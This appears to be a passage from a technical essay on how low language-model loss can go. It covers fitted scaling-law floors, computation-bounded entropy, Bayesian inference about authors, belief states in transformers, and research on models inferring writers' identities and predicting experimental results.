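Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same ambiguity with small models they trained to predict text byte by byte. The typical error of their fitted curve was 0.0193 bits with the floor set at 0.593 bits per byte, 0.0200 with the floor at 0.638, and 0.0191 when the program could choose any floor. These runs, which covered six model sizes and 13 amounts of training data, therefore provide almost no evidence for one floor over the other.

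A different ambiguity arises when every model in an experiment trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. If that number is 20, D is always 20N, both shrinking terms become powers of N with similar exponents, and researchers cannot separate the effect of too few parameters from the effect of too little text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for whether a set of runs varies this ratio enough, and 13 of 24 published designs failed it. The Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. The problem mostly affects A and B, and runs with a fixed ratio can still determine a constant for the combined curve. It therefore doesn't explain the disagreement about E in the Chinchilla data.

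### What an exact fit would measure

With perfect data and an unambiguous fit, E would still be the entropy of language only under further conditions. We can see what they are by starting with a source whose entropy is known. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on random walks through a network of points, in which every step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. From a point with 13 neighbours, the uncertainty about the next step is ln 13, or 2.56 nats. For a learner that simply counts how often each step occurs, they show that the expected loss is

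E + B/D + smaller terms,

and here E is exactly the entropy of the source. Nobody can make the same check for English, whose true distribution is unknown.

Barkeshli and colleagues also doubt the Chinchilla formula. It often fits measured losses significantly worse than other methods, and they find little theoretical support for it. They prefer to fit the loss against model size for a fixed amount of data, or against the amount of data for a fixed model size. Each of these curves has its own constant. If the Chinchilla formula were right, the constant for a fixed amount of data would be E + B/D^β, which is higher than E.

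A constant from a small experiment may lie far above the entropy merely because the experimenters kept something fixed. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues held the training data of their byte-level models at about 8.5 billion bytes, the curve for model size had a constant of 0.95 bits per byte. They estimated the floor on the same kind of text at 0.59 bits per byte.

A limited context has a similar effect. In their language experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the main features of earlier scaling laws using two-layer transformers with a 100-token context. Making such a model larger cannot reduce its loss below the minimum set by its short context.

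*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) works out the limit of the training loss for a context window of T tokens. The loss is an average over all positions in the window, so it approaches the average of the true uncertainties at those positions. That average includes the first few positions, where the model has almost no context, so it is at least as high as the entropy rate. Scheibner and colleagues measured a long, slow fall in loss, which suggests that the difference may be considerable for real text.

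The constant also depends on the text. The Chinchilla values of E apply to one training collection and one way of splitting it into tokens. At roughly four characters per token, their range of 1.69 to 1.91 nats per token equals 0.61 to 0.69 bits per character, near the lower end of Shannon's range.

Finally, E absorbs any error that shrinks too slowly to notice. If part of a model's loss is proportional to N^−0.04, that part falls by only 17 per cent when the model grows a hundredfold, and halving it takes a 34-million-fold increase. In any feasible experiment, most of that error would look like part of the constant.

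An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input from a compressed code. A large enough one could do so perfectly, so its error has no floor above zero. Yet in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that their scaling curves fitted substantially better with a constant than without. They suspected that some of the input had so little structure that the networks were learning it extremely slowly. This doesn't prove that the constant for language is also too high, but it shows that a good fit with a constant is not evidence of real randomness.

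One fitted constant for text looks too high. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took an earlier value of 0.437 nats per byte as the floor for loss on the C4 web pages, but they measured losses of 0.430 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.417 for GLM-4.5-Base. Unless these models had memorised enough of the pages to explain the difference, the constant reflected a limit of the models used to fit the curve, not of the text.

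### One floor for five families of models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by fitting several families of models together. A single family's curve can be fit with a lower floor if the decline is also slower. But families that predict the same text should have the same floor, even if their designs and training data differ, so any proposed floor must fit all the curves at once.

They used web pages collected in August 2026, so that few would be in the models' training data. From these they sampled 96 passages of up to about 1,000 tokens. Each model was given the first 64 tokens of a passage as context, and only its predictions after that point counted. The fit used 28 average losses from five model families: Pythia, two sets of DataDecide models, Qwen and Delphi.

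Each of the 28 losses is an average over two or more similar models, for example models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. This lets the researchers divide the loss into three parts:

average loss = E + A/N^α + c/N^γ.

The last term, the spread, measures how much the models in a group disagree. Pooling their predictions removes this part of the loss, so we can measure it without knowing the floor. The middle term is the error the models share, which pooling cannot remove.

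They first measured the spread at each size and fitted c and γ separately for each family. Then they held those values fixed and fitted the losses with one floor E shared by all families and a separate A and α for each. This second step fitted 11 unknowns to 28 measurements. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits.

To find the range of plausible floors, they set E to one value after another and refitted the other ten numbers each time. They kept every floor for which the total squared error was at most about 1.26 times the minimum, which gave a range of 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a much larger model that was not part of the fit, had already reached 0.334 on the same passages, so they lowered the top of the range to that value, or 0.48 bits. Even five families of curves determine the constant only loosely, since the fit alone allowed floors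 above a loss that a model had already reached.

The table shows the losses of several large models on these passages, in bits per byte, and how far each loss is from the best estimate of the floor and from the lowest floor in the range.

| Model | Loss | Above a floor of 0.458 | Above a floor of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.527 | 0.070 | 0.152 |
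| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.509 | 0.051 | 0.133 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.491 | 0.033 | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.481 | 0.024 | 0.106 |

On the best estimate, about 5 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is reducible. The lowest estimate of the floor makes it 22 per cent, and the highest makes it zero, because the highest estimate is this model's own loss. The fit used models of up to about 15 billion parameters, and none of the larger models has had a loss below the floor it predicts. This is only weak evidence for the fit, since the same would be true if the predicted floor were much too low.

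The true uncertainty is wider than the range from 0.260 to 0.334, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present as a test of how sensitive their results are to the floor. The range leaves out several sources of error, including the choice of passages and mistakes in the spread curves. They also found that a simpler formula, with one shrinking term for the whole reducible loss, predicts the losses about equally well. A shared floor still depends on the assumption behind Henighan and colleagues' proposal. All five families are transformers trained mostly on similar kinds of text, and the fit would include any lasting weakness they share in the entropy.

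The floor depends on the text. With the same method, the estimate for C4 is 0.385 nats per byte, or 0.56 bits, with a range of 0.46 to 0.60 bits. A separate estimate, extrapolated from the losses of published models, is 0.593 bits per byte for web pages selected for their educational quality. Those models could see at most the preceding 512 bytes, or roughly 90 words. The short context probably accounts for part of the increase, but the pages were also different.

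Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of the models tested on the educational pages, at 0.638 bits per byte, 0.044 above the estimated floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which did best on the recent web pages, had a loss of 0.682 on the educational ones. Its estimated reducible loss was 0.024 bits per byte on the recent pages and 0.089 on the educational pages, so a model that is close to the floor on one kind of text, at one context length, may be much further from it on another.

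## Unpredictable to whom? How the floor depends on information and computing power

The lowest possible loss on a text depends on what the predictor knows and how much it can compute. Suppose a letter begins "I am writing this on a", and the next word is a day of the week. If the predictor knows nothing else, all seven days are about equally likely and the entropy is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If it has seen the author's other letters, half of them written on Saturdays and half on Sundays, the entropy is 1 bit. If the date is at the top of the page, the entropy is zero. A loss of 1 bit is therefore the lowest possible for the predictor that has seen the other letters, but not for the one that has seen the date.

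### More information

Let Y be the next word, X the text so far and C some extra information, such as the author's name. The extra information lowers the floor by

H(Y|X) − H(Y|X, C) = I(C; Y|X),

a quantity called conditional mutual information, which is never negative. In a particular case C may leave the predictor as unsure as before, or even less sure, but on average it cannot raise the floor.

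The sentence about the cup shows this. Half of all writers might continue with "tea" 80 per cent of the time and with "coffee" and "cocoa" 10 per cent each, while the other half choose "tea" 20 per cent of the time, "coffee" 50 and "cocoa" 30. Together they give the earlier probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, with an entropy of 1.49 bits. If a predictor knows which group the writer belongs to, the entropy is 0.92 bits for the first group and 1.49 for the second, so its floor is the average, 1.20 bits. Knowing that a writer is in the second group leaves the entropy unchanged but makes "coffee" the most likely word instead of "tea".

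Even enough information to fill every gap that can be filled might not bring the floor down to zero. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Subhabrata Majumdar divides the information missing from a prompt into two parts. The resolvable part exists somewhere and someone could supply it, like a date, a company's existing code or a user's preferences. The unresolvable part has no fixed value, because what counts as a good answer depends on taste. An arithmetic problem lacks neither kind. A factual question may lack the resolvable kind, which a search could supply, and a request for a poem lacks some of both.

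Majumdar proves that extra context can never gain more than the resolvable part. The proof assumes that the context bears on the answer only through that part, so the result is close to a restatement of the definitions. Benchmarks also provide some evidence that writing tasks have a lower ceiling than mathematics tasks. On mathematics tests where the best models have similar scores, those scores are nearly perfect, but on most writing tests the best models have similar scores well below the maximum. A weakness shared by the models could also explain this pattern.

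How much of a text's entropy is irreducible depends on what the predictor has seen. The unresolvable part shrinks if the task is to predict a text that already exists. A poem may have no correct last line, but the poet did write one, and her drafts or a letter to her editor might reveal it. If we keep adding information of this kind until it includes a copy of the poem, the entropy falls to zero. Brown and colleagues had to rule out this extreme by requiring that whoever builds a model not know the test text.

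### More computing power

Majumdar counts formal proofs and arithmetic as fully determined by the prompt. But a predictor still has to work out the answer, and that can take more computing power than anyone has.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, describes a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet. Each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Multiplying large primes is quick, but finding them from their product is believed to be extremely hard, and much of modern cryptography depends on that belief.

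Suppose the primes are chosen at random and are each 1,024 bits long, or about 308 digits. About one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, which leaves about 2 to the power 1,013.5 primes to choose from. A random prime therefore has about 1,013.5 bits of entropy, and a pair listed with the smaller prime first has about 2,026.

If each line gives the primes first, any competent predictor pays 2,026 bits for them and nothing for the product, which it can calculate. If the product comes first, a predictor with unlimited computing power pays 2,026 bits for the product, factors it, and pays nothing for the primes. The total is the same in both orders because

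H(primes) + H(product|primes) = H(product) + H(primes|product).

A predictor that cannot factor the product also has a loss of at least 2,026 bits on it. It loses about 1,000 more bits on the first prime, although that prime has no entropy once the product is known. The second prime adds no loss, because the predictor can easily divide the product by the first. Moving the product to the end of the line removes the extra loss.

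The figure of 1,000 bits assumes that the predictor can only guess. In 1996 the mathematician Don Coppersmith found a fast way to complete a factor once about the first half of its digits are known, so a predictor that used this method would have to guess only about 500 bits and could compute the rest. With a fast factoring algorithm, it would not have to guess any of them, even though the list would be the same.

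Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Computing a hash is quick, but as far as anyone knows, the only practical way to reverse a good hash function is to guess texts and check them. Take a random password with 100 bits of entropy and a hash of 256 bits. If the password comes first, it takes 100 bits to encode and the hash adds none. If the hash comes first, a predictor with unlimited computing power still needs only 100 bits in total. A feasible predictor needs 256 bits for the hash, which looks like a series of coin tosses, and then 100 for the password. But a password with only 20 bits of entropy has about a million possibilities, so a computer could hash them all in advance and avoid the extra 256 bits. The feasible floor thus depends on how much time the predictor has.

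Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, ran the prime-number example as an experiment. They trained a model of about 400 million parameters on lines containing two primes below 100,000 and their product, and trained an identical model on the same lines in reverse. The table gives their results in nats per line.

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
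|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss, primes first | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Model, primes first | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Lowest possible loss, product first | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Model, product first | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

With the primes first, the model reached the floor on the primes but learned to multiply only imperfectly. With the product first, it extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime, then found the smaller one almost perfectly by division. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two orders to the difficulty of factoring. But an ordinary program can factor numbers this small in a tiny fraction of a second by trying at most 9,592 primes. The loss of 8.41 nats therefore reflects what this kind of network learned to do in the few steps it has for each token, and is weak evidence about the limits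 of feasible computing.

Ordinary prose shows a much weaker version of the same effect. For a source with stable statistics, the entropy rate is the same forwards and backwards, as *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) sets out. Yet when Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models to predict web text in both directions, the backward models had a higher loss, at 2.902 nats per token against 2.880 in English and 2.862 against 2.788 in French. Among the larger models, the backward ones did worse in every language tested, and in English and French the gap grew with longer context.

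Since the floor is the same in both directions, at least 0.02 nats of the backward model's loss in English, and 0.07 in French, must be reducible. The forward models may have reducible loss of this size or larger, because the comparison doesn't measure loss that both directions share. It also doesn't show whether the backward models do worse because the network can't carry out some calculations or because some patterns are slower to learn in reverse.

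### Measuring what a limited predictor can use

Shannon's entropy assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited ones. They begin with a set V of permitted predictors, for example all programs that finish within a certain time. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in the set can reach or approach:

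H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f(Y|X)], over all f in V.

Predictive V-information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this floor:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The set V must allow a predictor to ignore X, so that seeing X never makes prediction worse. If V contains every possible predictor, the two quantities are Shannon's entropy and mutual information. Adding predictors to V can lower the floor but never raise it. In the toy source where every second letter is *a*, for example, adding predictors that use the previous letter lowers the floor by exactly one bit per letter.

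In Shannon's theory, processing a message cannot add to the information it carries about anything else. Xu and colleagues show that processing can increase V-information. Unlimited computing power would reveal the enemy's plans in an encrypted message, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message makes its contents usable to that reader. The amount of V-information can also depend on which of two things is used to predict the other. A predictor that can multiply but not factor can compute the product of two large primes exactly, but it gets very little information about either prime from the product.

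V-entropy also has a practical advantage. Xu and colleagues prove that if the set V is simple enough, a sample of data gives an estimate of V-information with a known margin of error, a guarantee that is not available for the true entropy of English. Researchers also use V-information to study what neural networks represent internally. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the case in which V contains only linear predictors. V-information then measures how much a very simple program could read out of what a network has encoded.

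One weakness of V-entropy is that it ignores how hard the best predictor is to find. The set of all fast programs includes one with the enemy's secret key written into it, so messages encrypted with that key have a low V-entropy even if nobody could ever find the program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, and in their own measurements they count training as well as prediction toward the computing limit.

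They also separate what a limited observer can learn from what still looks random to it. Let X be a whole dataset. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to X within T steps, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of this best program is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. A long series of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it as well as possible, but its time-bounded entropy is high. A page that repeats one word has little of either. English has a large amount of both, since a good program needs a lot of grammar and knowledge and still leaves many words uncertain.

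The two quantities give a clear result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. For a seed of k bits and an output of n bits, Shannon's entropy is k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for fast programs the time-bounded entropy is at least

n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the negligible advantage that a fast program can have in telling the output from real coin tosses. As an illustration, a million bits grown from a 256-bit seed contain 256 bits of entropy for an unlimited predictor and almost a million for a feasible one. Their epiplexity is close to constant, so there is almost nothing to learn from them. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

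In one experiment, language models received a random row of 64 cells, each on or off, and had to predict the row after 48 steps of a fixed rule. At each step, the rule sets a cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The starting row determines the answer, so the true entropy is zero for every rule. The models learned one rule quickly and improved slowly but steadily on another. They made no progress on a third, called rule 30, as if the answers were random.

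Here too, the difficulty comes from the models. Any computer can carry out the 48 steps almost instantly, since they involve only 3,072 single-cell updates. In a further test with the slowly learned rule, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows abruptly overtook the one that answered directly, once it had enough computing power. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned to simulate the rule.

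### Does a text written once have a true probability?

All these definitions take an average over a true distribution p, but each text was written only once. We can't usefully define p by counting which words follow each passage, because almost any passage of a few hundred words occurs only once in a collection, apart from copies. The word after it would have a frequency of 100 per cent, the entropy would be zero, and the ideal predictor would be a copy of the collection. To avoid this, we have to treat different contexts as equivalent, or imagine a larger population of writers who might have produced the same passage. The floor then depends on how we do this.

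*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) raises the same problem for data about people. Suppose only three of millions of borrowers have a certain combination of high income and other favourable attributes, and two of the three default. Few people would say that such a borrower's true probability of default is two thirds. In tests on income data from four large American states, about 10 per cent of the best-tuned models' predictions differed by at least 10 per cent between training on one year of data and training on four. Accuracy hardly changed, so the data gave little reason to prefer either set of predictions. The argument seems at least as strong for text, because a long context is far rarer than any combination of income and age.

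They also show that a theory of learning can do without true probabilities. If a predictor is trained on a random part of a fixed collection of cases and tested on the rest, its error rates on the two parts will be close for the great majority of possible divisions, provided that the set of permitted predictors is not too complex and the training part is large enough. Their theorem covers right-or-wrong predictions and not log loss, but it suggests a modest interpretation of the floor in terms of frequencies, as the lowest average loss that a stated family of predictors can reach on a stated collection. The family has to be limited because it would otherwise include a predictor that has memorized the collection.

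In the Bayesian view, a probability describes what someone should expect given the information they have, so it can apply to an event that happens only once. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, treat the unknown source of the data as a random quantity F, whose prior distribution expresses the learner's initial uncertainty. They define the floor as the average entropy of the next token given F and all the previous tokens. Even a predictor that knows F completely has this loss.

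For example, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The source F is the choice of coin, and the floor is 0.47 bits per toss. A predictor that does not know which coin was picked starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss. This falls to 0.68 bits after one toss and approaches 0.47 as more tosses reveal the coin. The total excess above the floor, over all the tosses, is at most 1 bit, because the choice of coin contains only 1 bit of information.

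*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why the loss that Scheibner and colleagues measured fell slowly as the context grew. In its model, each text follows its own rules, called an effective grammar, which the preceding tokens gradually reveal. The excess over the limiting loss then shrinks as a power of the context length. The explanation assumes that little else contributes to the fall for long contexts.

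The Bayesian floor depends on what we include in F. The floor is high if F covers only the general habits of English writers, and much lower if F also covers this writer's plans for the next paragraph. Until a predictor reaches the floor, its predictions also depend on the prior, and two reasonable people may choose different priors.

Another measure, Kolmogorov complexity, needs no probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a text, so a single string can count as random if no program much shorter than the string produces it. A long string that repeats 01 is simple by this measure, but most strings of the same length are not. The exact figure depends on the programming language, which can matter a great deal for a short text, and no general procedure can compute it. The definition also sets no limit on how long the program may run, so the million pseudorandom bits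 have a very short description, just as they have a low entropy in Shannon's theory.

### Three floors

Even when the kind of text and the available information are fixed, there are three different floors: one for a predictor with unlimited computation, one for a predictor limited to feasible computation, and one for a given family of models. The table shows these floors for a fair coin toss and for a prime factor that comes right after its product.

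| Floor | Fair coin toss | Five-digit prime | 1,024-bit prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Feasible computation | 1 bit | 0 | hundreds of bits, if factoring is hard |
| Models like that of Papadopoulos and colleagues | 1 bit | at most 12.1 bits | about 1,000 bits |

The figures can only stay the same or rise from the top row to the bottom, because each row allows fewer predictors than the one above. The 12.1-bit figure is the experiment's 8.41 nats converted to bits, and it is an upper limit because another model of the same design might do better.

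The floor for unlimited computation is Shannon's entropy. For feasible computation, it depends on the time allowed and on which algorithms exist, including undiscovered ones. For a family of models, it depends on how we define the family, which could contain transformers of every size or of only one size. We could also restrict the family to models that a given training method can find, as Finzi and colleagues suggest.

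The constants fitted to scaling curves estimate the floor for a family of networks, so they include the extra loss from any calculations those networks cannot perform in the time they have for each token. Lists of arithmetic products and hashes are rare, so the three floors may be close together for ordinary prose, but nobody has measured the gaps between them.

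## What would a predictor have to know about authors and the world?

Knowing who wrote a text lowers its irreducible entropy, but most texts do not come with that information, so a predictor has to infer it from the words. A writer who spells "colour" with a *u* is probably not American, and one who mentions a drug's half-life probably has some medical training. The author is a hidden cause, something that shaped the text without being written in it. Other hidden causes include what the author knew, whom they were writing for and what had happened that day. These all affect which word is likely to come next, so an ideal predictor has to infer them as well as the text's clues allow.

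### A weighted average over authors

Write x for the text so far, w for a possible next word and z for a possible author. The ideal prediction is

P(w|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(w|x, z),

where the sum runs over all possible authors. Each author's own probability for the word counts in proportion to the probability that this author wrote the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same formula with z standing for a style or a task. When the next word arrives, Bayes' rule supplies the new weights:

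P(z|x, w) = P(z|x) P(w|x, z) / P(w|x).

An author gains weight if the word was more likely to come from them than from the average candidate.

Suppose an unsigned diary is equally likely to be by Anna or by Ben, who choose their drinks like the two groups of writers in the earlier example. Anna's probabilities for tea, coffee and cocoa are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and Ben's are 20, 50 and 30. If the first two cups in the diary are both coffee, the ideal probabilities for the next cup change like this:

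| Cups so far | Anna is the author | Tea next | Coffee next | Cocoa next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| coffee | 16.7% | 30% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| coffee, coffee | 3.8% | 22.3% | 48.5% | 29.2% |

For the first cup, the probability of coffee is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.30. Anna contributes 0.05 of this, so after the word "coffee" her weight is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. By the third cup, the predictions are close to Ben's.

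The hidden cause of a text can also be the task its writer is doing. If a text begins "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", the writer is probably translating into French, so the likely next word is "chien". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposes that language models pick up tasks from a few examples by inferring the concept the examples share. It shows that this ability appears in models trained on a mixture of simple artificial sources.

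The formula constrains only the probabilities a predictor outputs. Any program that gives the true probabilities satisfies it, whether or not the program contains anything like a list of authors.

### What it costs not to know the author

The formula also limits how much a predictor can lose by starting without the author's name. It gives the whole text a probability of Σ P(z) P(text|z). This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, including the term for the real author, z*. Taking minus the logarithm gives

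total loss ≤ loss of a predictor told the author + log 1/P(z*).

In the diary, as with the two coins earlier, the extra loss is at most 1 bit. If the first three cups are coffee, a predictor that knows the author is Ben loses 3 bits on them, and one that has to infer the author loses 3.99 bits.

If the author could be any of a billion equally likely people, not knowing which one adds at most log₂ 1,000,000,000, or about 30 bits, to the predictor's total loss on a text. Over an essay of 5,000 characters, that is 0.006 bits per character, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of the entropy of human text.

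A predictor that ignores the author altogether loses much more. If it gave tea, coffee and cocoa probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent throughout Ben's diary, it would lose an unnecessary 0.28 bits on every cup, and the total would grow for as long as the diary continued. Average loss therefore shows whether a model adapts to its author at all, but it depends very little on how quickly the model adapts. A model that takes 200 more characters than another to recognise the author, and loses an extra 0.1 bits on each of them, adds 20 bits to its total loss, or 0.004 bits per character over the essay.

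Models seem to learn this kind of inference late, perhaps because the reward is so small. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its loss at short contexts soon approached its final value, while its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. Inferences about a whole document need long contexts, but so do other long-range patterns.

### Belief states inside small models

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked inside small transformers to see whether they keep track of hidden causes. They trained the networks on artificial text from hidden Markov models, which have a few internal states and emit a symbol with each move from one state to the next. The network receives only the symbols, so to predict as well as possible it needs the information in a belief state, which is a list of probabilities for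 the hidden states, updated by Bayes' rule after every symbol.

One of their examples repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives each position a probability of one third. If the first digit is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. If the second digit is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random digit, so the reader knows that a 0 comes next.

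The same cycle shows why a predictor has to remember more than its prediction for the next digit. At the start, 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are equally likely again after "10", but now the next digit must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so it will reveal the position in the cycle, which the first digit could not. If that next digit is a 0, a reader who remembers the "10" can be certain that a 1 follows, while a reader who has forgotten it can be only two-thirds sure.

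In the main experiment, the machine had three hidden states and three symbols, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear formula to turn the 64 numbers in the network's final layer into the correct belief state, and its output reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared in the 80 per cent of cases they kept out of the fit. It disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so it was not an artefact of the method.

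In a second machine, many different belief states lead to the same probabilities for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same patterns appear in recurrent networks, an older design.

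These machines had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The experiments show that the belief states are present in the network, but not that the network computes them by anything like Bayes' rule. Ordinary language would have far more possible hidden states than a layer has numbers, so a network could store its beliefs only in compressed form.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while nudging its internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the current direction changed to one of its neighbours. A smaller model, with 110 million parameters, then learned from this text alone. A linear formula applied to the smaller model's internal activity identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by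 chance. An ideal observer, given the ring and the writing model's exact probabilities, reached 76.2 per cent.

Most of this success came from recognising how each direction affects the words, and little from knowing the order of the directions. A comparison model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring still scored 52 per cent on the same documents. Even so, the result is notable because each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the direction, mixed in with everything else that varies in prose.

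Nobody knows the correct belief states for a full-sized model trained on real text, which makes them hard to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that jointly behave like a set of probabilities. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the model's output better as a mixture than any single feature in the group did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. One of the five seemed to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, but the mixture's advantage over single features disappeared in the intermediate cases, where a graded belief should help most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

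### Working out who is writing

Shai and colleagues suggest that a language model faces a larger version of the same problem with people, because it has to work out both who is writing and what state that person is in at the moment. Language models can infer a lot about writers when asked. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of Reddit users and asked for personal details such as age, birthplace, occupation and income. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was right on its first guess 84.6 per cent of the time, across 520 profiles and eight kinds of detail. Human annotators had worked out the reference answers from the same profiles, so the models were faster than people but not necessarily better at the task.

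In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each user's posts to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. People who link to their professional profile are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues also point out that the agent used clues a skilled investigator would recognise, so the main change is in cost.

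These results show that the text contains the clues and that models can use them. They are weaker evidence about what a model infers while only predicting the next word. The agent could search the web and reason at length, but a base model has to assign its probabilities without doing either. In a further experiment that matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, comparing summaries by similarity alone found 4.4 per cent of the true matches at 99 per cent precision. Letting a model reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1 per cent.

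Yudkowsky imagines a far more extreme case in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Someone makes up a string of nonsense words, and a mind that has read the person's entire social-media history gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20 per cent. That mind would lose 2.3 bits on the word, compared with 23.5 bits for five random letters. But the example assumes that the history contains enough information to justify the 20 per cent. If it doesn't, even an ideal predictor would give the word a tiny probability.

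### Predicting the results of experiments

Some hidden causes of a text lie outside its author. The results in a scientific paper depend mainly on what happened in the laboratory, so a predictor that accurately models how the brain works should assign a higher probability to a true neuroscience result than to a false one. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a benchmark called BrainBench. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each that kept the background and methods but changed the outcome. The new version might replace "decreases" with "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions.

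Luo and colleagues computed each model's average loss on both versions of each abstract and counted the version with the lower loss as its choice, so the models did not have to answer a question. On 200 pairs, 15 models chose the real abstract 81.4 per cent of the time on average. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent, or 66.2 per cent counting only answers from people in the top fifth for expertise on the item in question. Base models did better than versions of the same models adapted for conversation, so the skill appears to come from learning to predict text.

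Several checks suggest that the models had not simply memorised the abstracts. They did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as drafts before training. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test items excluded, also beat the experts. The models used the description of the experiment, since their accuracy dropped sharply when they were given only the sentences with the altered results.

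The models may instead have detected traces of editing, which is harder to rule out. The false abstracts were edited versions of real ones, and an edited abstract may read slightly less naturally or fit its own introduction slightly less well. The experts saw the same traces, but models are much better than people at judging how likely a piece of wording is. Models and experts also differed in which items they found hard, with a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that even models trained on reversed text do very well on BrainBench. Models may therefore succeed without following an argument from methods to results.

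The models may also have learned what neuroscientists tend to report, which is not quite the same as how the brain works. The two kinds of knowledge are almost equally useful for predicting abstracts. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models combine many noisy signals from across the literature rather than deduce the answer.

Skill at predicting experimental results reduces average loss very little. When an experiment has two equally likely results, knowing which one occurred saves 1 bit. A predictor that is always 81.4 per cent sure, and right that often, saves 0.31 bits on average, while one with the experts' 63.4 per cent saves 0.05. The difference is about a quarter of a bit per abstract, or less than 0.0002 bits per character for a 1,500-character abstract.

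### Models that know nothing after a certain date

News reports depend even more directly on events. A normal language model's training data usually covers the events in its test text, so its loss reflects hindsight. To separate hindsight from foresight, several groups have trained models only on text from before a cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents such models for Polish, lists a dozen small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022 and a family of larger ones, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

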